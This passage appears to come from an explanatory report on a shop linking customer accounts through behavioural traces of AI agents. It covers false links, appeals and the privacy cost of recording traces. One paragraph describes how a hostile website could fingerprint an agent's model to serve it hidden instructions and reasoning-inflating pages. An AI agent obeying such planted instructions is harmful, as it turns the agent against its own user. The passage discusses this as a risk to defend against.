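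Rate limits are easy to reverse, and the shop may not need to establish common control to impose them. It can limit an account that sends 200 requests an hour, whoever controls it. A limit shared between two accounts does depend on common control, because it would penalise one customer for another's activity if the link were false.

Before closing accounts, the shop should have at least one piece of evidence independent of the rhythm, and someone should review the case. A public accusation names a party, so it also requires evidence connecting the accounts to that party, not just to each other. An accusation usually implies wrongdoing too, which common control doesn't establish. A company may have good reasons to run twenty agents, and the shop's rules may allow it.

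### Wrongly linked users and the cost of recording everyone

In the search of 10,000 accounts, closing every linked account would shut out many innocent customers. If the 5,000 false links fell at random, about 6,300 of the 9,980 accounts outside the operator's group would be closed. If the false links were all among the 100 customers with the same harness and prompt, only those customers would wrongly lose their accounts, but they would lose them for choosing popular software and following public advice.

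A customer who loses an account may also lose orders, stored credit or access to work. When accounts are falsely linked, one fraudulent account may lead the shop to close every account that resembles it. The owners may get no warning, like the investor whom Resy banned. A warning, a short delay before closure and an appeal to a person would give customers a chance to explain that they use the same product as someone else. Successful appeals would also help the shop measure its false-match rate, although the figures would omit customers who don't appeal.

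Collecting traces intrudes on privacy even when the shop accuses nobody. To find 20 accounts among 10,000, the shop has to record the other 9,980 too. It also has to record people, whose behaviour can quickly identify them. Kang and colleagues report that a study by Crichton and colleagues found people lose 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session. The script on Kang and colleagues' test website could record the mouse pointer's position about 60 times a second.

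An agent's traces can also expose its user to attack. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile website could identify the model behind an agent and then choose hidden instructions known to work on that model. It could also show the agent confusing pages that make the model reason at length, which raises the user's bill. The attack would be hard to notice because other visitors would see normal pages.

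The shop can reduce these risks by recording only the times of requests, keeping summary measurements instead of full traces, and deleting them after a few weeks. But reliable likelihood ratios require many traces from ordinary customers and repeated measurements after software updates. If the shop deletes the raw traces, it can't later check whether a habit that looked rare in March was already common.
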